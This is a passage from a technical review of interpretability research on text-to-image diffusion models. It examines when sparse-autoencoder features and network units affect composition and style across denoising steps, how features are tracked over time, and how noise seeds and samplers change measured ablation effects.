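$$\tilde a_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\sum_c f_c & \text{inside the chosen quadrant}\\[2pt] a_{ij} - \sum_c f_c & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

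The strength $\beta_{ij}$ is greater at positions where the features are already more active. The other intervention was meant to set a style by adding a single feature, such as one for a cartoon look, at every position.

Tinaz and colleagues tested the layout edit on ten objects and four quadrants, using a segmentation network to locate the object in the finished image. They tested the style edits on 1,000 prompts and counted an edit as successful if it brought the image any closer to the feature's labels according to CLIP, a network that compares images with text. They also measured how different the image looked from the unedited one using LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is zero for identical images.

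| Window | Objects in the chosen quadrant (chance: 25%) | Images closer to "cartoon" after the cartoon edit | Perceptual change from the cartoon edit | Visible result of the cartoon edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 77% | 0.65 | A different composition, without a consistent cartoon look |
| Middle | 35% | 94% | 0.38 | A cartoon look, with the composition preserved |
| Late | 23% | 85% | 0.11 | Small changes in texture |

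The "cartoon" feature therefore rearranges the picture in the early window, changes its style in the middle window, and does little more than alter the texture in the late window. The description "this feature makes images look like cartoons" is accurate only for the middle window.

The success criterion for style is lenient, since late edits pass it 85% of the time even though their effect is barely visible. The average gain in CLIP similarity separates the windows better, at 0.019 for middle edits, 0.010 for early ones and 0.007 for late ones. The paper's text also swaps the early and late success rates averaged over all three tested styles. The rows of its results table give 69% for early edits and 78% for late ones.

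The layout edits also differed in strength, with a nominal setting of 4,000 in the early window, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late one, so the fall from 80% to 35% isn't a comparison at equal strength. Weaker edits probably don't explain the whole fall, because the middle edits were already strong enough to distort the images without moving the objects. In one case, an edit meant to move a large book to the top left turned a tea cup there into a second book. The style settings were nearly equal (8, 10 and 10), and the style pattern held over a range of strengths.

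A harder problem is that the cartoon feature may not be the same feature in all three windows. Each window used a different autoencoder, and Tinaz and colleagues matched features between them by the similarity of their labels. They note that features from separately trained autoencoders are not directly comparable. The experiment therefore changed when the intervention happened and probably also which direction it added. The early features were also less distinct from each other, with an average label similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.34 at the last step. The early "cartoon" feature may simply be a poor way to control style, in which case its failure wouldn't show that early steps have no influence on style.

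### Readable layout and changeable layout

In the same study, Tinaz and colleagues also tested how early the features reveal the layout of the finished image. For 5,000 new prompts, they used the labelled features to predict a mask for each object named in the prompt, then compared these masks with masks from the finished image. Features from the first step already gave an average overlap score of about 0.26, although the model's prediction of the clean image at that step contained nothing recognisable. If two masks have the same area, a score of 0.26 means that they share about 41% of it. The score rose until the middle of the run and then levelled off, partly because the reference masks were imperfect.

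With a deterministic sampler, the noise seed and the prompt determine the finished image, so the denoiser's early activations can reflect where an object will end up before the clean prediction shows it. Part of the overlap could also come from patterns common to most pictures, such as the ground being at the bottom.

Interventions show that the layout is still easy to change at the first step, although it can already be partly predicted from the activations. By the middle of the run, it is much easier to predict and very hard to change. A prediction only indicates where the objects will be if nobody intervenes, so an intervention is needed to test whether they can still go somewhere else.

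A match between a unit and an object at a late denoising step is weaker evidence that the unit helped produce the object than the same match in a GAN. When a unit in a GAN's generator matches trees, no picture of trees exists yet, so the unit can't be detecting them in one. At a late denoising step, the trees are already in the denoiser's input, so a unit could outline them perfectly without contributing to their presence or position.

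### Two experiments from 2023

Evidence that early steps matter more for content predates the work with sparse autoencoders. Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, tried to correct images in which Stable Diffusion 1.4 attached an adjective to the wrong object, for example by drawing a yellow sunflower and a pink flamingo when the prompt asked for the opposite. They worked with the model's cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the image draws on each word of the prompt. Their method, SynGen, computes a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that is low when the map of an adjective overlaps with the map of its own noun and stays apart from those of unrelated words. It then shifts the state against the gradient of that loss:

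$$z' = z - \alpha\,\nabla_z \mathcal{L}$$

SynGen did this in the first 25 of 50 steps. It corrected the errors less well with fewer steps and blurred the images with more. In an example with a red crown and a golden strawberry, the maps of the two objects stayed separate after the intervention stopped, which suggests that the later steps preserved the corrected arrangement. On one set of 177 prompts, human raters found that the share of adjectives attached to the correct object rose from 59% to 95%.

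Using 25 steps was a practical choice, and it doesn't locate the decisive steps very precisely. Every window started at the first step, so a short window in the middle might have worked too. Repeatedly shifting the state could also cause the blur, regardless of what the later steps normally do.

In a 2024 workshop paper, *Unraveling the Temporal Dynamics of the Unet in Diffusion Models*, Prasad, Chen and colleagues skipped denoising steps in GLIDE, another text-to-image model. They used 100 prompts and 100 denoising steps. Skipping a single step, by jumping straight to the next noise level, barely changed the image. Skipping five consecutive steps had a clear effect that depended on when they occurred. Near the start, it changed the content of the picture. Later it left coarse noise and caused smaller changes in content, and near the end it affected only the fine noise.

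They then set parts of the U-Net to zero for five steps at a time, a method they adapted from GAN Dissection. Removing the two deepest decoder blocks changed the content in the early phase but had little effect from about step 70 onwards. From there, the images kept a structural similarity of at least 0.8 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. Removing eight blocks became tolerable only from about step 60. Removing the topmost skip connections, which carry fine detail across the network, still left noise in the image at later steps.

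These results suggest that the same part of the network can be important early in the run and almost dispensable later. But the evidence of redundancy covers only short windows. When Prasad and colleagues removed the deep blocks for more than seven consecutive steps, the similarity fell below 0.8. A part that seems redundant in a five-step test may still be needed over the rest of the run.

### When does a new prompt stop having an effect?

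The three windows in Stable Diffusion 1.4 are too wide to show when a property becomes fixed. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) measured this more finely by changing the prompt partway through generation, in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*. A run might begin with "a realistic photo of a person" and switch to "a realistic photo of an old person" at some step. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, then judges whether the person in the finished image is old. Repeating this with 100 noise seeds for every switching step gives a curve of how often the new concept appears.

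The team did this for about 800 combinations of concept and context in five models. They discarded seeds for which the original prompt already produced the concept. If too few seeds remained, they used guidance to push the original run away from the concept. This might also make the concept harder to insert later. The curves stayed similar when the team rephrased the prompts or used other vision-language models as judges.

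Sammani and colleagues give each switching point as a number $\tau$ that falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. For accessories in Stable Diffusion 2.1, a switch still succeeded in 70% of runs as late as $\tau = 0.58$ on average, and in half of runs as late as 0.46. The models fixed style, time of day, weather, season and colour early, and age and gender around the middle. Accessories stayed changeable longer than other human attributes.

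These curves measure how late a concept can be introduced. They don't isolate the contribution of a single step, because the new prompt is used from the switch until the end of the run. If the success rate drops from 70% to 50% between two switching points, using the new prompt during the steps between them made the difference in about 20% of runs, given that all later steps also used it.

The timing depends on context as well as on the concept. In SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, a baby could be inserted later into a playground scene than into a bus stop scene, while the opposite was true for a teenager. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, generally required an earlier switch to the new prompt. A new style stopped affecting a bowl of fruit after about $\tau = 0.5$ but could affect a kitchen interior for longer. Introducing two concepts together could also shift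 the window. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, "female" and "sketch" could each be inserted later when the new prompt contained both.

An earlier switch also changed more of the rest of the picture. In an editing test with 88 pairs of prompts and 20 seeds per pair, the average CLIP similarity to the original image was 0.77 when the switch came at the point where insertion succeeds 90% of the time, and 0.93 when it came at the 30% point. A strong early effect on a property therefore doesn't show that the intervention is specific to that property.

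Sammani and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, starting with the concept in the prompt and removing it later. Deletion tended to stop working considerably earlier than insertion, although the timing varied and they consider this measure less stable. One explanation they offer is that starting with the concept primes the run towards it, so it persists after the prompt changes. If the same is true of units, there may be steps at which insertion can still add an object but ablation can no longer remove it. A single score that combines insertion and ablation, such as the average causal effect used for GANs, would hide that difference.

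### Is style fixed early or in the middle?

In the prompt-switching experiments, style was among the properties fixed early, but Tinaz and colleagues could set it reliably only in the middle window. Part of this conflict may arise because the interventions end at different times. A switched prompt stays active for all later steps, while the early feature edit stops after 40% of the schedule. The remaining steps run with unaltered activations and no request for a cartoon in the prompt. If a cartoon look requires continued intervention, those steps could restore a photographic look while keeping the new composition.

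The deletion results complicate this explanation, because a concept prompt can have a lasting effect even when it is present only at the beginning. Sammani and colleagues don't discuss style separately there, so we can't tell whether style is an exception. If it isn't, a weak early feature becomes a more likely reason for the failed cartoon edits.

The two studies also set different standards for success. A prompt switch succeeds only if the vision-language model answers that the image is in the requested style, while a feature edit succeeds if it increases CLIP similarity at all. An experimenter can also raise the strength of a feature, whereas the effect of a switched prompt is limited by the model and its guidance setting. So the feature edits in the middle window might produce some cartoon-like texture at steps where a new prompt would no longer change the style. To settle the question,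 someone would have to apply the same intervention twice in one model, once in an early window only and once from the early window to the end.

### A pulse at the predicted critical noise level

A different approach is to predict the most sensitive noise level from the model's dynamics and then test the prediction. Ambrogioni (2026), in *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models*, did this with EDM2, a model that generates 64×64 photographs of a chosen ImageNet class directly in pixels. The theory predicts that broad light and dark patterns meet unusually little resistance at the noise level where large-scale structure forms, so a small push towards such a pattern would have a large effect on the final image.

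To find this level, Ambrogioni nudged the state with wave patterns of different widths and measured the response of the sampling equation. Let $\lambda_n$ be the response to a pattern with $n$ waves across the image. In the notation used above for the denoiser's Jacobian, it equals $(1-J_n)/\sigma$, where $J_n$ is the denoiser's response along that pattern, so a value near zero means that the dynamics hardly push the pattern back. The responses to the broadest patterns give a length $\xi$ through the fit

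$$\frac{\lambda_n}{\lambda_0} \approx 1 + \xi^2 (n k_{\min})^2, \qquad k_{\min} = \frac{2\pi}{L}$$

where $L$ is the width of the image. A large $\xi$ means that broad patterns meet much less resistance than finer ones. Ambrogioni took the noise level at which the median $\xi$ peaked, over all classes and runs, as the critical level.

The experiment then applied a short pulse of strong guidance towards the class and left the rest of the run unguided. The pulse was centred on the critical noise level in one condition and on a random noise level in the other. Each condition had 40 images for each of 10 classes. According to a separate image classifier, pulses at the critical level produced images that matched their class better than pulses at random levels did, for almost all of the classes.

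Ambrogioni concludes in the main text that changes affect large-scale structure more at the critical stage, but qualifies this in the supplement. Pulses of equal width may cover different numbers of actual steps, and the result does not establish a peak in sensitivity or separate the predicted mechanism from other effects of timing.

This problem could be serious, because the random centres were spread evenly over noise levels from 0.002 to 80, so about 87% of them lay above 10. At such high noise, guidance has little detail to act on because the clean prediction is still blurry, and the steps are also much further apart. On the 64-step schedule that Ambrogioni used to study EDM2's dynamics, a pulse one unit wide would cover six or seven steps around $\sigma = 1$. Near $\sigma = 80$, where neighbouring steps are almost seven units apart, most such pulses would fall between two steps and have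 no effect.

The result is good evidence that the timing of guidance matters, but guidance at many moderate noise levels might have beaten this random baseline. A stronger test would apply the same number of guided steps at each noise level across the whole range and check whether the effect peaks where $\xi$ does.

### Do the stage boundaries transfer to other models?

Tinaz and colleagues chose the boundaries between the early, middle and late windows in Stable Diffusion 1.4 rather than measuring where the transitions occur. They expect other models to behave similarly because they think the training objective shapes the features more than the architecture does, but they didn't test this.

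In GLIDE, the strongest changes in content came from the steps above 85, where the model's noise schedule also rises most steeply. With a different schedule, the strongest changes could come from other step numbers, even if the same noise levels mattered most.

The prompt-switching experiments are the best available evidence on whether these patterns transfer between models. All five models fixed concepts in a similar broad order, from scene-wide properties to accessories, but the timing differed. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev fixed concepts earlier and more abruptly than Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and PixArt-alpha. The first two are rectified-flow models, which learn nearly straight paths from noise to image. For accessories, the latest switch that succeeded half the time was at $\tau = 0.41$ in SDXL and $\tau = 0.53$ in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Architecture alone doesn't explain the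 split, because PixArt-alpha is in the slower group even though it uses a transformer instead of a U-Net.

Some of the difference may come from the time axis. Sammani and colleagues align the models by dividing each timestep by 1,000, but the same timestep can correspond to different noise-to-signal ratios in a rectified-flow model and an older diffusion model. Plotting the curves against that ratio would show how much of the difference remains.

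The critical-pulse result has narrower support because it comes from one model, which works directly on pixels. Ambrogioni expects that the instabilities could be quite different in latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, whose compressed states lack the same regular spatial organisation. A critical noise level from EDM2 is therefore no guide to the noise level at which a unit in Stable Diffusion will matter most. Even within one model, a boundary measured on one kind of prompt can be wrong for another, as the bowl of fruit and the kitchen interior show.

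## Does a unit do the same job at every denoising step?

Adding the "cartoon" feature to Stable Diffusion 1.4 changed the composition early in the run and the style in the middle. The later steps may process the same change differently, or the feature itself may do something different at each step. Both explanations are possible whenever a unit's measured effect varies over the run.

The first-order rule keeps them apart. Suppose that an ablation at step $i$ replaces a unit's activation $a_i$ with the value $c$. If the change is small, the clean prediction shifts by

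$$\delta D_i \approx (c-a_i)\,g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the rate at which the clean prediction changes with the unit's activation. The matrices of the remaining steps then carry this shift to the finished image. Differences in later consequences come from those matrices. A change in the unit's own job would appear in $a_i$, which reflects what the unit responds to, or in $g_i$, which is what it writes into the prediction.

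The model uses the same weights at every denoising step, but a unit's job can change because its inputs and the activations of the layers that process its output differ between steps.

### How the timestep reaches a unit

A denoiser usually turns the timestep into a vector, the timestep embedding, and feeds it into many layers. In many U-Nets, each block converts the embedding into one number per channel and adds it to that channel. Diffusion transformers, which process the image as a sequence of patches, often use adaptive layer normalisation instead. They rescale each patch's activations to a standard mean and spread, then compute

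$$\tilde n = n\,(1+\gamma_t) + \beta_t$$

for each channel, where $n$ is the normalised activation and the scale $\gamma_t$ and shift $\beta_t$ depend on the timestep.

Suppose a unit outputs $\tilde n$ when it is positive and zero otherwise. If $1+\gamma_t$ is positive, the unit is on when $n$ exceeds $-\beta_t/(1+\gamma_t)$. With $\gamma_t = 0.5$ and $\beta_t = -1$ at an early step, this threshold is 0.67. With $\gamma_t = 0$ and $\beta_t = 0.5$ at a late step, it is $-0.5$. If $n = 0.5$, the unit is off at the early step but has an activation of 1 at the late step, even though the weights are the same at both steps.

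The embedding may not be essential, however. In *On the Redundancy of Timestep Embeddings in Diffusion Models*, Chávez (2026) reports that U-Nets and diffusion transformers without a timestep embedding can match or beat the usual versions on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, by measures that include the Fréchet inception distance. Chávez also argues on theoretical grounds that, under certain conditions, the best possible denoiser doesn't need the timestep, and suggests that the network infers the noise level from the image. This is plausible because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at high noise their spread alone gives the noise level to within about 1%.

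But a network that infers the noise level still has to behave differently at each level. For the single Gaussian discussed earlier, the ideal denoiser multiplies its input by $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, and this factor changes with $\sigma$ whether the network receives $\sigma$ or estimates it. The result is therefore evidence that a network doesn't need an embedding, but not that its units keep the same role at every step. It also doesn't imply that a model trained with an embedding, such as Stable Diffusion, doesn't use it.

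### Why a fixed ablation value changes its meaning

Even if a unit responds to the same things at every step, the typical size of its activation can change. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, compared the activations of one layer in the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 across a 50-step run. The first 10 to 15 steps formed one group with similar activations, and the remaining steps formed a much longer group whose activations differed mainly in scale. When they kept only every tenth step and replaced the activations in between with rescaled copies of the last one kept, the average squared error was 14%, and it rose to 41% when they kept only every 25th step.

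Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) found in *TIDE* that the activations in a diffusion transformer changed most abruptly around the timestep when contours appeared in the image, so the drift is not always gradual.

A unit might have a mean activation of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 at an early step, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25 at a late step. With a fixed threshold of 2, the unit would count as on almost everywhere at the early step and almost nowhere at the late step, even if it responds most strongly to the same objects at both steps.

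The usual ablation values have similar problems. Setting the unit to its mean over both steps, 2.5, lowers the typical activation by 1.5 at the early step but raises it by 1.5, or six standard deviations, at the late step, so the late "ablation" is a large insertion. Setting the unit to zero always lowers it, but by 4 at the early step and 1 at the late step. Setting it to each step's own mean removes only the differences between images and positions and leaves the average contribution in place.

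Adjusting the threshold at every step corrects for drift, but it can also hide a real change in when the unit operates. If the top 1% of a unit's activations at each step count as "on", a unit whose activations fall almost to zero late in the run will appear just as active as before.

### Four ways to follow a feature over time

A unit keeps the same place in the network at every denoising step, even if its job changes. A feature is defined only by a dictionary, the set of directions that a sparse autoencoder learns, so whether the "same" feature is active at two steps depends on how the researchers built the dictionary.

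Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder, with its own dictionary of features, for each part of the run. Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024), in *Revelio*, did the same for several noise levels of Stable Diffusion 1.5. This method doesn't assume that a feature stays the same from one dictionary to the next, so anyone who wants to follow a feature has to match the dictionaries afterwards.

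Training a single autoencoder on activations pooled from all steps produces one shared dictionary, in which each feature has the same direction throughout the run. A feature therefore counts as the same one at every step by definition, even if later layers begin to use it differently. Yeung and colleagues trained such a dictionary for comparison, after normalising every channel separately at each step. Each direction is thus fixed only in the normalised activations, and it can change somewhat between steps in the network's own activations.

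TIDE also uses one dictionary per layer, but scales and shifts the activations by different amounts at each timestep before encoding them. These amounts start from the values in the transformer's own adaptive layer normalisation. The method assumes that features correspond across steps once the channels are rescaled and shifted.

The measured benefit is small. Averaged over 28 layers of PixArt, a text-to-image transformer, TIDE reduced the reconstruction error on new data from 0.0123 to 0.0102. The average cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations rose from 0.935 to 0.944, and from 0.962 to 0.964 when the autoencoders trained on random samples of patches. Huang and colleagues also show examples of using the features to remove Rococo decoration from a building and to make a boy look older, but they report no success rates. Their training objective penalises differences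 between neighbouring timesteps, so any smooth change in the features over time may partly result from the training.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use a simpler variant in *CASL*. They add a learned vector $e(t)$ to the activation $h$ before a shared linear encoder $W$. Since $W(h+e(t)) = Wh + We(t)$, this only changes each feature's threshold from one timestep to the next. They trained the autoencoder only on timesteps 999 to 500, the noisier half of the range, so we can't use it to tell whether a feature keeps its meaning at late steps.

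Yeung and colleagues learned a dictionary of whole trajectories. Each training example was the sequence of activations at one image position from six steps, spread evenly over the denoising run. A feature is therefore a sequence of six directions, one per step, which may differ from each other.

Much of each activation carries over from the previous sampled step, so an autoencoder trained on the raw sequences would spend many features on content that merely persists. To avoid this, the team fitted a linear prediction of each normalised activation $h_i$ from the one before it, and trained the autoencoder on the first activation and the prediction errors:

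$$r_i = h_i - (W_i h_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The predictions explained 67% of the variance, compared with 57% for simply carrying the previous activation forward. If $u_i$ is the direction that a feature adds at step $i$, its direction in the normalised activations is

$$\phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i$$

A feature can therefore first appear at one step and then follow the path that the linear prediction gives. This method treats it as the same feature as long as it stays on that path, even if its direction changes considerably.

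About 64% of the features had at least three fifths of their unpredicted change in a single transition between sampled steps, compared with 4% for a dictionary trained on raw sequences. Part of this gap comes from measuring change relative to the linear prediction. With simple differences between neighbouring steps, the figures were 59% and 37%.

### Do the better definitions give better interventions?

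Yeung and colleagues compared several dictionaries on the same Stable Diffusion 1.5 activations. They generated images for 290 pairs of prompts, switching from one prompt to the other at one of four steps, and trained a classifier to identify when the switch happened from the change in the features. They also used the features to steer images towards the new prompt, then measured the gain in CLIP similarity at the same perceptual change (an LPIPS distance of 0.25).

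| Dictionary | What makes a feature the same at two steps | Activation variance explained | Switching step identified (chance: 25%) | Steering gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, trained on prediction errors | Nothing, until someone matches the dictionaries | 44% | 63% | 0.365 (0.198 to 0.535) |
| Shared | One direction | 53% | 35% | 0.204 (0.031 to 0.371) |
| Whole trajectories, raw | One learned sequence of directions | 58% | 31% | 0.330 (0.175 to 0.487) |
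| Whole trajectories, prediction errors | A direction that follows the linear prediction | 47% | 45% | 0.337 (0.195 to 0.489) |
| None, using activations directly | Not applicable | Not applicable | 51% | 0.319 (0.157 to 0.486) |

The separate dictionaries have a built-in advantage at identifying the switching step because each of their features belongs to a known step. Among the methods that follow a feature through time, training on prediction errors identifies the switching step best, although it reconstructs the activations less well. Good reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to whether a dictionary identifies when a change happened.

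The only statistically clear difference between the methods in the steering results is the advantage of the prediction-error trajectories over the shared dictionary. Adding the difference between average activations, which requires no dictionary, worked about as well as using the best features. An edit can succeed under several conflicting definitions of a feature, so its success can't show which definition is right.

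The team compared its method with a TIDE-style dictionary in a different model, a diffusion transformer that generates images of a chosen ImageNet class. They switched the class at one of three steps and used a classifier to identify which step it was. With the five most informative features, the classifier was right in 62% of cases for the trajectory dictionary and 54% for the conditioned one, compared with 33% by chance. A classifier given only the total size of the change was right in about 85% and 90% of cases, respectively. Once the team removed the size information, the two sets of five features performed equally well.

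A feature may follow the linear prediction without its earlier activation causing the later one. The matrix $W_i$ describes how activations usually follow one another in normal runs, where both may reflect the same developing image. Yeung and colleagues leave the causal role of their features open. A direct test would be to ablate a feature at one step and check whether it falls at later steps by the predicted amount.

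### A concept can move from one block to another

A unit belongs to a single layer, so it can stop representing an object because another part of the network takes over. Lei and Yao (*SharedSAE*, 2026) looked for such movement in SDXL using one dictionary for four blocks and all 50 steps. One block is in the half of the U-Net that shrinks the image grid, one is in the middle, and two are in the half that enlarges it. Each block has a small adapter before the shared encoder to compensate for differences between blocks, and each feature's threshold is adjusted according to the timestep.

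For most concepts, the shrinking-half block had the largest share of the concept's activation throughout the run. That share generally declined, while the shares of the middle block and one enlarging-half block grew. For trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes, Lei and Yao show a feature in the shrinking half that fades during the run and another in the enlarging half that rises. The leading features within each block also changed. In the shrinking-half block, the overlap between a concept's top five features and its top five at the first step fell from 0.746 to 0.485.

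Lei and Yao describe this as a redistribution of the concept, but a block's share can grow without the block becoming more active. If a concept's activation falls from 80 to 30 in the first block and stays at 20 in the middle block, the middle block's share rises from 20% to 40%. The individual features that rise are better evidence, but they are selected examples. The training objective also pulls the other blocks' average feature activations towards those of the middle block, so it partly imposes the correspondence between blocks.

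The choice of features is also fairly sensitive to the noise seed. When Lei and Yao repeated the search for a concept's top ten features with different seeds, the average overlap was 0.525, which means about seven of the ten were the same. When they used different halves of the prompts, about nine were the same.

If the redistribution is real, attributing a horse to one unit could be right at an early step and wrong at a late one. Ablating a unit in the shrinking half might remove the horse early on but do little later, when a unit elsewhere carries more of the concept. A weak late effect would therefore not mean that the network had stopped representing the horse. An experimenter could suppress the early features in one block and check whether the later features in another still appear. If they don't, the later features depend on the early ones.

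The successful interventions with SharedSAE don't show whether a unit does the same job at every denoising step. On 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity, suppressing the relevant features reduced the number of images flagged by a detector from 59 to 1. But Lei and Yao made the edit across the covered blocks and the denoising run, so the total doesn't show which block mattered at which step. Their reconstruction result is also hard to interpret. The shared dictionary left 40% of the variance unexplained over SDXL's 50-step run, compared with 49% for separate block dictionaries, but the separate dictionaries came from a one-step model and their figure covers only one denoising step.

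### Class information peaks at intermediate noise

An image's class is easier to identify from a layer's activations at some noise levels than at others, which is another sign that the layer's role changes. In *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues added different amounts of noise to real images, passed them through diffusion models, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations. The classifiers were most accurate at an intermediate noise level and less accurate for nearly clean or very noisy images.

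They explain the peak with a simplified model in which each image has a class-specific part with a standard deviation of 1 and unimportant details with a smaller standard deviation $\delta$. If the ideal denoiser can identify the class, it multiplies the two parts by

$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+\sigma^2}$$

respectively. For $\delta = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.4$, it keeps 86% of the class-specific part but only 20% of the details, which makes the class easier to read. At much higher noise, the denoiser can no longer tell the classes apart and its output blends them. The peak therefore reflects a balance between removing distracting detail and keeping the class identifiable. It disappeared when Li and colleagues trained models on so few images that they memorised them, and accuracy then simply fell as the noise increased.

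The best noise level also depends on the task. Kim and colleagues found that activations from one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 distinguished pet breeds and aircraft models best at about timestep 25, on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise. An intermediate timestep was better for broad object categories. The differences can be small. Accuracy on pet breeds, for example, was 88.6% at timestep 25 and 86.9% at timestep 200.

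A search for units that match objects may therefore work best at a noise level where class information is easy to read, even if ablating those units has its largest effect at a different level. These studies read activations from noised real images and did not intervene in generation. The peak was also measured over a whole layer, so it could arise because one unit changes its role or because different units encode the class at different noise levels.

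### What would show that a unit keeps one role?

To show convincingly that a unit does the same job at every step, an experimenter would need to test both what it responds to and what it writes. To test the response, they could add several levels of noise to the same finished images and check whether the unit ranks the images and positions in a similar order each time. Comparing ranks avoids the drift in scale. For example, a unit would pass this test if it responded most strongly to trees at every noise level where trees are still detectable.

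The immediate change in the predicted clean image is more informative about a unit's effect on the output than the change in the finished image, which later steps also affect. If the unit does the same job at every step, ablating it should produce the same kind of change in the same places each time, apart from the blur at high noise. The experimenter should also scale the ablation to the spread of the unit's activations at each step, so that an intervention of ordinary size at one step isn't extreme at another.

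A swap experiment would separate the unit's immediate effect from what later steps do with it. The experimenter ablates the unit at an early step and records the resulting shift in the clean prediction. They then run the model again from the same noise seed with the unit intact, and add the recorded shift to the clean prediction at a late step. If the finished image matches the one produced by ablating the unit at that late step, the unit has much the same immediate effect at both steps, and any difference between early and late ablation comes mainly from the steps that follow. If the images don't match, the unit's immediate effect has changed.

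The cartoon experiment, which used separate autoencoders, needs a simpler control first: adding exactly the same direction in all three windows.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a unit seems most likely to have a stable role after the first 10 to 15 of 50 steps, when the middle block's activations differ mainly in scale across steps. Even then, the following layers may use similar activations differently at different steps.

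## How do the noise seed and the sampler change a unit's measured effect?

A unit that does the same job at every denoising step can still have a large effect on one image and none on the next. The size of the effect depends on the noise seed, whether the sampler adds fresh noise, and guidance.

### A unit's effect varies from seed to seed

In a paired run, the experimenter generates an image twice from the same starting noise, once with the unit intact and once with it ablated. With a deterministic sampler, only the starting noise has to match. *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models* (2025) lists this reproducibility as an advantage of such samplers. With a sampler that adds fresh noise, both runs also need the same random numbers at every later step. Otherwise, part of the difference between the images comes from the noise.

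Each pair gives the effect for one seed, so many pairs give a distribution of effects. Suppose an object appears in 60 of 100 images, and ablating a unit removes it from 15 of them and creates it in 5 others. The object now appears in 50 images, a net effect of 10 points, but its presence changed in 20 images. Ablating a second unit might remove the object from 10 images and create it in none, which is the same net effect. The second unit consistently supports the object, while the first may affect something else, such as the composition, that makes the object more likely in some images and less likely in others.

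Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The standard errors of the net effect with paired seeds and with two independent sets of 100 seeds are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15+0.05-0.10^2}{100}} \approx 0.044 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4+0.5\times0.5}{100}} = 0.07$$

The same 10-point effect is therefore 2.3 standard errors from zero with paired seeds but 1.4 with independent ones. With independent seeds, a researcher would need about 2.6 times as many images to match the paired precision, and couldn't tell that 20 images changed.

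This gain in precision depends on the two images in a pair staying similar. If an early ablation made every image unrelated to its original, we would expect about 30 losses and 20 gains, and the paired standard error would also be 7 points.

### Some seeds favour certain layouts

Seeds differ in systematic ways. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, generated 512 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 8 seeds, 8 kinds of object and 8 backgrounds, always asking for four objects. They averaged the cross-attention maps for the object word and found that attention was concentrated in different areas of the image for each seed. With prompts for two objects, images from seed 50 tended to show them side by side along a diagonal, and 14 of 16 had the right number. Images from seed 23 often had the objects squeezed into small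 areas, and only 3 had the right number.

They then compared five seeds on 480 images each, using a vision-language model to count the objects. The best seed produced exactly four objects in 41.0% of images, and the others did so in 28.3% to 31.9%. The overall difference is statistically significant ($p = 1.2\times10^{-4}$), but it comes almost entirely from the best seed. Chance could easily produce the spread among the other four. On 120 images of new kinds of object, the best seed produced the correct number in 38.3% of cases and the worst in 17.5%, so the advantage was not specific to the original objects.

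In an ablation experiment, running 480 prompts with one seed is therefore no substitute for using many seeds. If the seed tends to put objects on the left, a unit that is active on objects will also tend to be active on the left, whatever the prompt. Ablating it only on the right would then have little effect, and adding prompts wouldn't reveal that the seed was the reason.

Averages over a broad benchmark can hide the seed's effect on individual images. *VisualPrompter* (2025) reports almost identical scores across five seeds for two text-to-image models, on a benchmark of more than a thousand prompts. It attributes the stability partly to averaging over so many prompts, and adds that the seed may still affect the layout. Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Determinism of Randomness* that changing only the seed can greatly alter an image's composition, quality and faithfulness to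 the prompt.

The starting noise seems to influence layout mostly through its coarse structure. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a deterministic sampler and measured how well the layout survived by correlating small greyscale copies of two images. With a new seed, the correlation was 0.10. Keeping the noise patterns of up to eight cycles across the image and redrawing everything finer gave a correlation of 0.74, even though this replaced 98% of the noise's variance.

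### A paired difference may not be specific

If images generated with and without the ablation use the same noise, the ablation caused any difference between them. The difference may still be unrelated to the unit's particular role, because some images would also change after an unrelated intervention.

Yue and Vance found a clear example of this by changing number words in prompts. They used the same starting noise for both prompts in each pair and counted the objects with a detector. They added one to each count, and the table gives the typical factor by which the result changed, converted from their average logarithmic changes.

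| Change to the prompt or noise | Requests for 2 to 8 objects | Requests for 12 to 30 objects |
|---|---|---|
| A different number | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| The same number in digits | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| "Photograph" instead of "photo" | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| A new seed | 1.3 | 1.6 |

For small numbers, changing the requested number changes the object count far more than the trivial edits do. For large numbers, all four changes have similar effects, and the larger request produces more objects in only 41% of the pairs whose counts differ. A researcher who tested only the number word in a paired experiment would correctly find that it changes the count, but might wrongly conclude that asking for more objects produces more.

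The same could happen with a unit. If ablating an unrelated unit with a similar immediate effect also removed the object from 15 images and created it in 5, the original result would be weak evidence of the first unit's role. Seeds near the boundary between two outcomes are especially likely to switch after any small change.

### What changes when the sampler adds noise

*Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (2022) gives the deterministic and stochastic versions of DDIM side by side. In the notation used here, the stochastic update is

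$$x' = x - 2\left(1-\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\right)(x-D) + \sqrt{2(\sigma-\sigma')\sigma}\;z$$

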